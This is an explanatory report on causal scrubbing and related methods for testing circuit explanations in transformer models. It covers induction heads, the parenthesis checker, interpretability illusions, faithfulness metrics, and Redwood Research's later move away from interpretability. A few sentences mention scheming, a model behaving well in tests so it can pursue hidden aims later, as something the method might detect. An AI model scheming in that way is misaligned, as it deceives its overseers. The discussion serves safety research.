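# Whether rigorous testing of circuit explanations is worth its cost for AI alignment

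## What a circuit explanation claims and how causal scrubbing tests it

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out which computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Training creates these computations by adjusting the network's weights, which can number in the billions, until its outputs are good, so there is no human-written source code that explains them. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, particularly want to understand these computations because a model could behave well in tests and still contain something dangerous.

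This research usually produces an explanation of one behaviour, which claims that a few parts of the model, connected in a particular way, carry it out. Such explanations are easier to propose than to check. *Causal Scrubbing*, a late 2022 post by eight researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, introduced one way to check them. The method uses an explanation to generate many interventions on the model that should leave the behaviour intact if the explanation is right, then measures how much of the behaviour remains.

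### Components, activations and circuits

Today's language models are mostly transformers, a type of network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. For each token, the model builds up a long list of numbers, layer by layer. A component's activations are the numbers it produces on a given input. Unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, activations change with the input, so researchers look there for traces of what the model is computing.

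*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer architecture in a way that much later work has adopted. Each token position has a running total, called the residual stream, and every component reads from that total and adds its output to it. MLP blocks do this one position at a time, while attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query from the current token, and a key and a value from each token it can draw on. The better a token's key matches the query, the more weight that token gets. The head then adds up the values, which hold the content to copy, in proportion to those weights. The residual stream can therefore be written as a sum with one term per component, and the experiments below all depend on being able to change one term while leaving the others alone.

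A feature is a direction in a model's activations, or sometimes a single unit, that researchers take to stand for one concept. The definition goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah and colleagues, 2020), a paper on image models that described a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. Circuits in language models have more varied components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) lists attention heads, whole MLP blocks, individual neurons, and the features found by sparse autoencoders (second networks that learn to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary). In every case, a circuit is a small set of connected components that supposedly carries out one behaviour, and it includes the connections between them.

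A researcher can list components that matter for addition and still know little about how the model adds. Li and Subramani automatically extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, including addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice science questions. At the level of heads and MLP blocks, the circuits for different examples of the same task were similar. With the better-known of two discovery methods, shared components made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit. But knocking out another task's circuit reduced accuracy on a task nearly as much as knocking out its own, with a difference of only 0.7 percentage points. The two methods' circuits for the same task also overlapped less than the circuits that the better-known method found for two different tasks.

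In this report, a circuit hypothesis is a claim about which components matter for a behaviour and what each one computes.

### The induction head as a circuit hypothesis

The best-known example in language models is the induction head. Elhage and colleagues first described it in two-layer models, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) described it more fully in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A comes up again, the model raises its probability for B. For example, a passage might mention Mr. Dursley and later break off at "Mrs. Durs". If the tokeniser splits the name into " D", "urs" and "ley", the passage ends on "urs". Since "ley" followed "urs" earlier, the model predicts "ley" again.

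According to the standard account, two attention heads in different layers do this together.

1. A "previous-token head" in the earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of the first "ley" now carries a mark to the effect that "urs" came before.
2. The induction head in the later layer forms a query from the current token, "urs", and looks for a key that matches. The mark at "ley" supplies it.
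3. The induction head copies the value at that position, which is the token "ley", and so raises the probability of "ley" as the next token.

This is a circuit hypothesis because it identifies two heads and specifies what each contributes. It also implies that much of the rest of the model does not matter. The query should depend only on the current token, and the key should depend on the previous-token head but not on the other heads in that layer.

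Few people doubt that induction heads exist and do something. Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as mostly correlational for the claim that these heads account for most of a large model's ability to learn from its context. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova later disabled a small share of the induction heads in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern-recognition tasks fell by up to about 32%, close to chance. This shows that the heads matter, but knock-out experiments are poorly suited to testing whether the three steps above correctly and completely describe what they do.

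### Three ways to knock out a component

Ablation means knocking out a component to see what changes. Three kinds are common. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resampling ablation replaces it with the component's activation on another input.

Suppose a component produces 2 on half of all inputs and 10 on the other half. Zero ablation replaces its output with 0, and mean ablation replaces it with 6. The later parts of the model have never received either value from this component, so if the behaviour breaks, the cause may be the lost information or the unfamiliar value. Resampling avoids this problem by putting in a 2 or a 10, which is why Redwood Research preferred it. When researchers say that a component doesn't matter for some behaviour, they usually mean that the behaviour doesn't need any information the component's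 activation holds about the current input, rather than that the component could be deleted. Resampling keeps the usual spread of values and removes only their link to the current input.

The choice among the three still matters. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) examines how four models of seven to nine billion parameters judge statements true or false, using pairs of statements that differ only in the fact asserted. It places every intervention on a component on one scale. At +1 the component has its normal activation, at 0 it is halfway between its activations on the true and false versions, and at −1 it has its activation on the opposite statement. Zero and mean ablation fall at points on this scale that vary from prompt to prompt, and the position of resampling depends on the donor input. Two researchers who both report ablating the same neuron may therefore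 have removed quite different amounts of signal.

The same experiments bear on self-repair, a long-standing problem in ablation work. When a researcher removes a component, other components seem to compensate, which makes the removed one look less important than it was. Ahmad and colleagues found that 68 of the 81 downstream directions that the ablated components could reach responded reliably and roughly in proportion to the dose. Most of these, 52, were counterweights, which push against the main signal in the intact model too. On this account, the apparent repair happens because removing the signal also removes the opposition to it, not because other components compensate.

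Knocking out a single head therefore supports only a limited conclusion. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) lists further ways these experiments can go wrong. The code may ablate a different quantity from the one intended, and an accuracy score already at its floor can't show further damage. Causal scrubbing also replaces activations and measures the result, but it leaves far less to the experimenter's choice because the hypothesis determines which replacements to make.

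### Writing the hypothesis as two graphs

For that to work the hypothesis has to be exact. Redwood Research's formal version has three parts.

The graph G is the model drawn as a network of computations, with arrows showing which feeds into which. It usually ends with the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. Researchers may redraw the model in any way, such as by splitting a sum into its terms or combining many components into one node, as long as the output stays the same on every input in the dataset.

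The graph I is the interpretation. Its nodes are things a person can understand, such as "is the first number above 3?".

The correspondence c maps each node of I to the node of G that supposedly does its job. No two nodes of I can share a node of G, and every arrow in I must also exist in G. According to the hypothesis, any node of G that c leaves out is unimportant for the behaviour, and so is any arrow of G without a counterpart in I.

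If a node of I represents whether a value is above 3, the hypothesis implies only that two inputs with the same answer are interchangeable for the corresponding component. It does not specify how the component encodes the answer, such as which activation stands for yes, and the test does not require this information.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents a general theory of matching an opaque model to a simpler algorithm. The theory was developed separately from causal scrubbing but rests on much the same idea. One difference is that causal scrubbing only makes swaps that should leave the model's behaviour unchanged, while work on causal abstraction also makes swaps that should change the output and checks that it changes as the simpler algorithm predicts.

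### Scrubbing a toy model

Redwood Research explains the procedure with a tiny model that receives three numbers and outputs True or False. Parts A, B and C take in the numbers, and part D combines their outputs into the answer. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second number is above 3, and D outputs whether at least one of these checks is true. The hypothesis does not include C or the third number.

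Two inputs are enough to show what this permits: (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), both with the correct answer True.

One kind of replacement swaps activations that have the same meaning under the hypothesis. While the model runs on (5, 6, 7), the experimenter can replace A's activation with the one it has on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both inputs. If the hypothesis is right, this should not hurt the model's performance. The same swap is not allowed for B, since 6 is above 3 and 0 is not. It is allowed for D, whose activation should carry only whether at least one check is true, which is the case for both inputs.

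The other kind of replacement applies to whatever the hypothesis leaves out. C's activation can come from any input. A should use only the first number, so its second and third numbers can come from any input. B should use only the second, so its first and third can too.

The algorithm makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run. It first draws a reference input, whose correct answer it will use for scoring, and then works backwards from the output. At each node, it identifies the other inputs that would do equally well there according to the interpretation, picks one at random, and moves on to the parts that feed that node. Here is one possible run with (5, 6, 7) as the reference; the inputs other than the original two are invented.

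| Part | What the drawn input must have in common | Input drawn | What the part actually receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | at least one check true, as for (5, 6, 7) | (8, 0, 4) | the activations of A, B and C from the rows below |
| A | first number above 3, as for (8, 0, 4) | (9, 1, 2) | 9, then 0 and 6 from a random input |
| B | second number not above 3, as for (8, 0, 4) | (2, 1, 9) | 1, with 7 and 2 around it from a random input |
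| C | nothing | (1, 7, 3) | 1, 7, 3 |

Once the draws reach the raw numbers, the computation runs forward. A runs on (9, 0, 6) and should signal true, B runs on (7, 1, 2) and should signal false, and C runs on an unrelated input. D combines the three results. If the hypothesis holds, D outputs True, which matches the reference answer, even though neither of the two inputs that guided the run was fed to the model. The algorithm repeats this over many reference inputs, and the average loss is the scrubbed loss.

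Suppose the hypothesis is wrong and A really responds only to first numbers above 6. The intact model still gets both original inputs right, the first because of B and the second because of A, so checking only those two answers would not reveal the error. Under scrubbing, A will sometimes receive a 5 in a run where B receives a second number of 3 or less. D then gets two negatives, the model outputs False where the answer is True, and the loss goes up.

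Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements an explanation permits at the same time, which makes the test severe. This also seems necessary for giving the explanation as a whole a single score, a goal that Buck Shlegeris, who co-authored the method, has since defended.

### Recovered loss

A scrubbed loss means little without something to compare it to. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a document version of the Redwood posts, place it on a scale between the intact model and a baseline:

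recovered loss = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − model loss)

Say the baseline loss is 5.0, the intact model's loss is 3.0, and the scrubbed model's loss is 4.7. The model's advantage over the baseline is 2.0, of which 0.3 remains after scrubbing, so the hypothesis recovers 15%. A scrubbed loss of 3.0 would give 100%.

The score can fall outside the range from 0% to 100%. In the same example, a scrubbed loss of 5.4 gives −20%, and the score could exceed 100% if scrubbing happened to remove something harmful. Chan and colleagues describe the score as an aid for comparing losses and warn against reading much into it as a fraction.

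The result also depends heavily on the baseline. The standard baseline in causal scrubbing shuffles the model's outputs among the inputs, so that each output is paired with the wrong input. This baseline is very easy to beat, because a confident model with shuffled outputs is confidently wrong much of the time, and its loss is higher than that of a guesser who knows only the overall odds.

### The parenthesis checker

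The team's first demonstration used a small transformer with three layers of two attention heads each, which classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. It classifies 99.99% of the random test strings correctly, with a loss of 0.0003. Shuffling its outputs raises the loss to 4.30.

A string is balanced if it has equally many opening and closing parentheses and no parenthesis closes before it has opened. From earlier work on this model, the researchers believed that it ran those two checks separately, reading from right to left. They thought two heads passed on the result of the count and a third passed on whether the nesting depth ever went wrong. They wrote this down as a formal hypothesis, tested it with causal scrubbing, and revised it.

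| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Recovered loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads report equal counts, one reports nesting | 0.52 | 88% |
| The two count heads also check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% |
| As in the row above, plus an account of where the count heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% |
| As in the second row, plus a position-by-position account of the nesting head's input | 0.68 | 84% |
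| Both added accounts together | 1.22 | 72% |

The method was most useful in the step from 88% to 93%. Plots of the heads' outputs had suggested that the count heads also responded to strings beginning with a closing parenthesis, and the score rose once the hypothesis included this. The first score alone could not have shown that something was missing, since 88% does not look bad. After that, the scores drop as the claims become more specific. A vague hypothesis permits few swaps, so it has few chances to fail, whereas testing the last hypothesis in the table combines up to 51 different inputs in a single run.

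A score of 72% on this scale is a weaker result than it sounds. The team called its explanation reasonably but not completely accurate, and later acknowledged leaving out an unfavorable comparison. About 26% of the test strings were balanced, and a baseline that ignored its input and always gave that probability would have a loss of roughly 0.57, less than half the scrubbed model's 1.22. The team still thought the result meaningful, because the scrubbed model gives very confident answers, so each mistake adds a lot to its loss, and some recalibration would probably bring the loss down substantially. That seems fair, since the scrubbed model classifies 82% of strings correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would get about 74%.

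### Induction in a two-layer model

The second demonstration, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, tested the standard account of induction heads in a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks. The researchers scored the model only at tokens after which induction tends to help. Their baseline also differed from the one in the parenthesis work, because they ran only the two induction heads on an unrelated text and left the rest of the model intact. This raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the recovered loss is the percentage of that 0.053 increase that a hypothesis eliminates. The percentages therefore measure how well a hypothesis accounts for the contribution of the induction heads, and they aren't comparable with those for the parenthesis checker.

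The standard account includes separate claims about the induction heads' queries, keys and values, so the team could scrub each on its own and then all three together.

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Allows for the average attention of all first-layer heads to the current and previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
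| Query and key may draw on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads run without any scrubbing | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead, three of those heads count as attending only to the current token, for the query | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Special treatment of quotation marks, "a", "an" and a few other tokens | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The textbook three-step account of induction heads recovers 35%. Its weakest part is the query, which evidently depends on more than the current token. Letting the heads match a run of several tokens closed much of the gap. *Not induction heads created equal* (Saanum, 2025) similarly found that five induction heads in a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, use the context before a repeated token to choose among its possible successors. The three-step account therefore leaves out most of what makes these particular heads useful, though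 the result hardly refutes the idea of induction heads. Some researchers from the original induction-head work guessed roughly this score when the team asked them in advance, so they already suspected that the account was incomplete.

In every row, the last column is within 1.5 points of the product of the three separate scores (for instance, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is about 0.36). Three claims that each look passable combine into an explanation that fails, so a researcher who tested them only one at a time would think much better of the standard account.

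The table also shows that the team chose to accept a lower score for a more specific hypothesis. The 91% hypothesis scored that high partly because it didn't specify how four of the heads work, which they found unsatisfying. Their more specific hypothesis scored 86%, and they raised this to 89% by adding a rule for cases in which the previous-token head skips over the neighbouring token, as it often does with quotation marks. They considered the rule partly wrong and said it could easily be improved.

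In 2022 the authors imagined using the method as a standard check on explanations of powerful models shortly before deployment, or as the scoring rule in an automated search for explanations. They thought it might even help detect scheming, in which a model behaves well so that it can pursue hidden aims later. So far they had applied it to two very small models, one of them trained on a task that a programmer could solve in a few lines. The explanation of each model had needed several rounds of revision and still left part of the behaviour unexplained. Within months the team had left interpretability for other work, while other researchers carried on with far larger models and mostly looser tests. The disagreement is over whether such thorough checking is worth the effort if the aim is safe AI, or whether the same effort would achieve more if spent on exploring large models, or on tools judged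 by how well they perform on safety tasks, whether or not anyone can explain how they work.

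## The case for strict testing

Strict testing means deriving interventions from the full stated hypothesis and measuring whether the behaviour persists under them, rather than relying on a few demonstrations the researcher picked. Without it, a reader usually has to understand both the explanation and the behaviour in depth to judge whether a published explanation is right. Redwood Research argued in 2022 that this would not scale to larger models, subtler effects or bigger research teams, and looked to software engineering for a better method. In property-based testing, a programmer states a rule that a program should always obey, such as that sorting a list never changes its length, and a tool generates random inputs to find one that breaks it. Because the tool picks the cases, the programmer can't avoid the awkward ones. Causal scrubbing tests a circuit hypothesis in the same way, using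 random activation swaps as the cases.

Researchers can also rerun a mechanical test each time they revise an explanation. The Redwood team did this when studying induction heads, and thought it would have been much harder to reach an equally precise hypothesis with ad hoc checks.

The case for strict testing depends largely on how often plausible explanations are wrong. Several experiments since 2022 suggest that they often are, and that the usual demonstrations are a poor way to detect the errors.

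### Interventions that work for the wrong reason

The most persuasive way to show that part of a model stores a fact is to change that part and get the new behaviour the claim predicts, but this can apparently work even when the claim is wrong. ROME, an editing method from 2022, makes a small change to one layer's weights so that the model gives a new answer to a factual prompt, such as a different city for the Eiffel Tower. Other researchers later found that such edits also work in layers where the fact apparently isn't stored.

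Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explained how this can happen. Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input. On input x, the units take the values x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero, so the output equals the third unit.

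Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher wants the network to behave as if it were 5. The three units have values (1, 0, 1) when the input is 1 and (5, 0, 5) when it is 5, so copying the third unit's value from the second case to the first changes the output to 5. The researcher can get the same output without changing the third unit, by copying only the sum of the first two units and keeping the difference between them fixed. This sets them to 3 and 2, and the output, which is twice the second unit plus the third, is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This intervention works by using information from the first unit to change the second, which affects the output but is zero on every real input, so the network never produces its output this way when it runs normally.

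Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on indirect object identification, the most studied task in circuit research. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. In the standard account, by Kevin Wang and colleagues, some attention heads signal the position of the repeated name, and later heads use that signal to pick the other name. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from the MLP block between these two groups of heads.

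Makelov and colleagues searched this block and the residual stream with distributed alignment search (DAS), which optimises for a direction in the activations whose replacement changes the answer in the intended way. They then swapped activations between sentences with the two names in opposite orders, and measured the percentage of the model's preference for the right name that disappeared. A figure above 100% means the preference reversed.

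| What the swap replaced | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction, minus the part that the relevant later computation ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Replacing the MLP block's whole activation slightly strengthened the preference, when it should have weakened it if the block carried the signal. This casts doubt on the 46.7%, which on its own looks like a real but partial finding. The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Makelov and colleagues even found a more effective direction in the MLP block after replacing its weights with random numbers. They saw the same pattern for factual recall in a larger GPT-2 model, and showed that a ROME-style weight edit is roughly equivalent to an intervention on a single direction. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence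 of where the model stores the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defended DAS, which some of them had invented. They rejected the word "illusion" because the directions are real facts about the network, and argued that good directions would also fail the check in the table's second row. They calculated that, in the three-unit network, this check cuts the third unit's effect by 80%, giving an output of 1.8 instead of the correct 5.

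This objection concerns scale. Removing part of a direction shortens the vector, and Wu and colleagues intervene with the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues define a swap with a vector of length one, and rescaling the shortened vector to that length brings the output back to 5. But the misleading direction then also gives 5, so the check doesn't distinguish good directions from bad ones in such a small network. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that these labels are somewhat arbitrary there, because rotating the hidden units exchanges the roles of the two directions.

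Wu and colleagues' doubts about the evidence from GPT-2 are more convincing. Swapping along the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. Their own successful uses of DAS reached about 85%, so they would call the GPT-2 result a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues think a single component can matter without changing the answer by itself, since three components of that strength would together change it.

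Later work confirms that the problem can occur, but not how common it is. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations away from their natural distribution. This is sometimes harmless, but it can also activate hidden pathways that produce the expected answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built a test with known answers by planting extra pathways in four models of up to seven billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behaved as before. Yet on a task about choosing "he" or "she", DAS ran mainly through planted pathways in 81–100% of its successes, at least for pathways that show up as unusual activity in single units. Checking whether the altered activations looked natural didn't help identify the misleading successes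 on this task, because by two common distance measures they were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were.

Liu and Chen detected reliance on hidden shortcuts in at most 0.8% of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models. In Qwen2.5-7B the share was about 30% on a grammar task, but only when they excluded the direction the model actually uses from the search. Their detector is unreliable when every neuron in a pathway stays within its usual range, so the low figures could be underestimates. Hidden shortcuts may well be rare in ordinary models, but an optimised search is good at finding them where they exist, and a successful intervention looks the same whether or not it uses one.

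Researchers can also be misled without any optimisation. Papers often assign a role to an attention head on the strength of several kinds of evidence that agree with each other. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separated four properties:

- A head is necessary if zeroing it damages the model's answers on the prompts in question.
- It is decodable if a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can tell from it which computation the prompt asks for.
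- It is reversible if restoring its normal activation on the same prompt repairs the damage.
- It is transferable if moving its activation into a prompt that asks for a different computation makes the model carry out the original one.

Quirke tested heads in three models of seven to eight billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. One favourable case was clock-time questions in Qwen, where zeroing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, against at most 0.486 for other kinds of question. Restoring the leading head's activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. A further test showed that what this head carried wasn't specific to addition. Moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but an activation from a prompt that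 also asked for subtraction raised it by 1.338. Without that second measurement, the first would seem to show that the head carries the instruction to add.

All eight heads or groups of heads that Quirke lists as having the first three properties failed to transfer cleanly. The test may have missed a transferable signal, though. Inserting a known task direction raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for another task, the situation in which the heads failed. The full test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Quirke concludes only that the usual evidence for a transferable signal isn't enough, not that the models lack one.

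### How well published circuits hold up

For a whole circuit, rather than a single direction or head, researchers usually report a faithfulness score, which measures how much of the behaviour remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. By this measure, Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary-and-John task kept 87% of the full model's preference for the right name.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recalculated the score with small changes to the method. The original test had ablated whole components outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated individual connections, which fits the way the original paper specifies its circuit, the median rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Using resampled values instead of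 averages tended to lower the score, as did ablating at every token position, and some combinations gave scores below 0%. Scores also varied widely between prompts under a single method, with outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so an average of 87% can come from prompts that score far too high and far too low.

Miller and colleagues counted seven different methods across seven earlier circuit studies. Some of the differences change the question being tested. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer that reports the proportion of x's among the characters so far. The model was compiled from known code, so its algorithm is known. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resampling, which puts identical positions back.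 Three automatic circuit-finding methods had appeared to make errors on this model and a similar one, but they made none when all three worked on connections and were compared with the correct circuit as defined by resampling.

Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit claim has no definite meaning until it specifies the prompts, the ablation and the measure. Causal scrubbing requires researchers to settle much of this in advance, but not the choice of baseline.

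*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) replaced the single score with statistical tests. Each of its three strict tests is based on something an ideal circuit would do.

The equivalence test compares the circuit with the full model on each example. If they are equally good, each should beat the other about half the time, and Shi and colleagues accepted any share between 40% and 60%. For the independence test, they knocked out the circuit and scored the rest of the model. If the circuit held everything relevant, the remaining model's score on an example should be statistically independent of the full model's score.

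The minimality test looks for connections that the circuit doesn't need. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new connections, and record how much performance changes. They repeat this many times to find the typical effect of removing a useless connection. If removing one of the circuit's own connections has no larger effect, that connection is probably useless too.

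They applied these tests to six circuits. Two came from compiled models with known algorithms. The other four, which researchers had found in trained models, were for induction, the Mary-and-John task, predicting variable names in the documentation of Python functions, and completing phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
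|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Mary and John | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

Only the compiled circuits passed every test. Just two trained circuits passed any, and both came from toy transformers. Some of the passes are weak evidence, because a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the statistics don't detect a fault, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests would miss one.

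The minimality failures were substantial. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the later-year circuit and about a fifth of those in the Mary-and-John circuit without making either less faithful. Both circuits had been standard examples, and other researchers had used them to grade automatic methods.

The circuits were far from arbitrary, though. Shi and colleagues also ran two more lenient tests, which compare a circuit with random ones. A circuit passes the sufficiency test if it reproduces the model's behaviour better than random circuits of a chosen size. The Mary-and-John and later-year circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. A circuit passes the partial necessity test if knocking it out does more damage than knocking out a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits passed when the random ones came from the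 rest of the model, and all but the Python circuit passed when the random ones could come from anywhere in the model.

The second of these tests also had the problem that Miller and colleagues had described. When Shi and colleagues ablated by inserting activations from a similar prompt with key words changed, knocking out the Mary-and-John or later-year circuit did more damage than knocking out the whole model. This didn't happen with zero ablation. They concluded that knock-out damage alone can't establish a circuit's quality.

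A circuit can also score well while combining several mechanisms, because standard methods average over all the examples of a task and return one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested these methods on a dataset that was half addition and half a memory task, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, here Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

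| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two separate circuits clearly don't explain each other's task. Almost all of the mixed circuit's connections came from one or both of them, but its scores don't show that it is a mixture.

Rai and colleagues then asked whether an ordinary task might also be such a mixture. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant in up to three models. In 43 of the 136 pairs of variants they compared, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for questions about the first object listed scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions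 about the eighth.

The 7 pairs are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. A one-way result is ambiguous, because one variant may need everything the other needs and more. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples by which connections matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. In the 7 clear cases, this grouping mostly separated the two variants. For the remaining pairs, it did not consistently reveal more structure than random grouping.

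Running the circuit on one example at a time can't expose a mixture, because each example uses only its own half. Causal scrubbing should be more likely to expose it, because a hypothesis with one mechanism for the whole task permits swaps between any examples it treats as equivalent. If the model processes those examples differently, some swapped activations will lack information that the rest of the computation requires, and the recovered loss should fall.

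### Keeping checks where others can find them

Most of these faults were found because someone re-examined another group's result, which academic careers do little to reward. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue that such checks should be routine. Their main example is a pair of peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper eventually showed that both were partly right, and that differences in method had made their results impossible to compare. Until then, an outsider had no good way to decide which account to trust.

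Lan, Quirke and colleagues propose a public platform for what they call continuous reviewing. Researchers could post replications, failed experiments, partial results and criticisms at any time, and each post would stay attached to the claim it concerns. Much of this material is now in chat servers and social media threads, where newcomers rarely find it. Public profiles would credit researchers for checking claims as well as for making discoveries.

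Lan and colleagues want checks that prove useful to become written guidelines, each open to challenge and revision. They point to biology, where a shared standard sets the minimum that researchers must report about certain gene experiments so that others can interpret and repeat them. They also want software that records which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If one of those turned out to be wrong, the software would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following it. AI agents could trace the dependencies and rerun code, and humans would check the results.

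Formal standards could discourage unusual research, or make a study seem more rigorous than it is just because it meets them. Lan and colleagues respond that the guidelines should cover only minimal requirements and never serve as the sole test of quality. They also consider the view that practical success, such as reliably steering a model, is proof enough. They answer that someone still has to define success and check that the benchmark resembles real use.

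The platform is still only a proposal, and it would need many active users to be useful. Ordinary research also resolved the contradiction that motivates it, though slowly. However, the proposal addresses a gap in Redwood's comparison with software. Software tests are useful to a large team partly because they stay with the code and run again whenever someone changes it, which isn't true of a causal scrubbing result in a blog post.

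### Partial explanations and false ones

A sceptic can accept all these results and still object to strict tests, because almost every explanation of a trained model fails them, including some that are surely partly right. The textbook account of induction heads recovered 35% under causal scrubbing, yet few researchers would call it false. If failure only means that an explanation is incomplete, a strict test mostly confirms what everyone already assumed.

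Testing the explanation of induction heads also showed which part of it was weakest, and this guided the revisions that raised its score to 86%. A failed test that shows what an explanation is missing is useful even to someone who never doubted the general idea.

Researchers can't tell a partial explanation from a false one without testing it. The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2's MLP block accounted for 46.7% of the model's preference, and anyone who stopped there would have reported a partial explanation. Two further checks, both following from the claim that the block carries the signal, showed that the explanation was wrong. The Mary-and-John circuit failed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests, but it beat random circuits several times its size, so "partial" is a fair description. Both conclusions required several tests with different criteria.

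Whether incompleteness matters also depends on the claim. A score of 35% is compatible with "these heads help with induction" but not with "this is how the model does induction." Researchers often establish the first claim and then write as though they had established the second. Writing down a hypothesis and scoring it makes this mistake harder to make.

The objection is partly right. Redwood Research allowed only swaps that the hypothesis treats as exactly equivalent, but in practice it accepted hypotheses that did not preserve all of the model's performance. It described this as an inconsistency in its approach. An explanation that recovers 86% of the loss is better than one that recovers 35%, but nothing in the method justifies stopping at 86%.

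## Why the authors of causal scrubbing turned to other work

Redwood Research had developed a strict method for scoring explanations but had not settled what score would be good enough. Within months of publishing it, the group gave up trying to explain models in this way. Buck Shlegeris, who led the work on causal scrubbing, and Ryan Greenblatt, another of the method's authors, discussed the decision at length in a January 2026 podcast from Redwood Research. They had already defended their pessimism in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a December 2023 written dialogue with Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

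They give four reasons. First, well-known explanations scored poorly when the group measured them. Second, a study of how small models make one everyday choice found many minor heuristics. Third, the research didn't suit the group's talents. Fourth, after thinking about how AI companies might behave under time pressure, the group favoured more modest projects. The first two reasons are evidence about neural networks, while the other two depend on who is doing the research and how long they think they have.

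### Low scores for familiar explanations

Redwood started working on interpretability in late 2021, after researchers at Anthropic shared unpublished work on transformer circuits. The following year, a Redwood team found the circuit for the Mary-and-John task. Shlegeris says his main contribution was telling the team to find the biggest circuit ever.

By late 2022 the group could score explanations numerically, and it tested some that various people had given over the years. Shlegeris said on the Redwood Research podcast that the scores were unimpressive and that this shook the group, which had thought some of these explanations were good. The textbook account of induction heads scored a disappointing 35%, and he has called the results for the Mary-and-John circuit mediocre. Greenblatt also felt misled by the literature, which had given him the impression that researchers had pinned down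 their hypotheses much more firmly than they had. He acknowledges that he and his colleagues may have read the papers carelessly.

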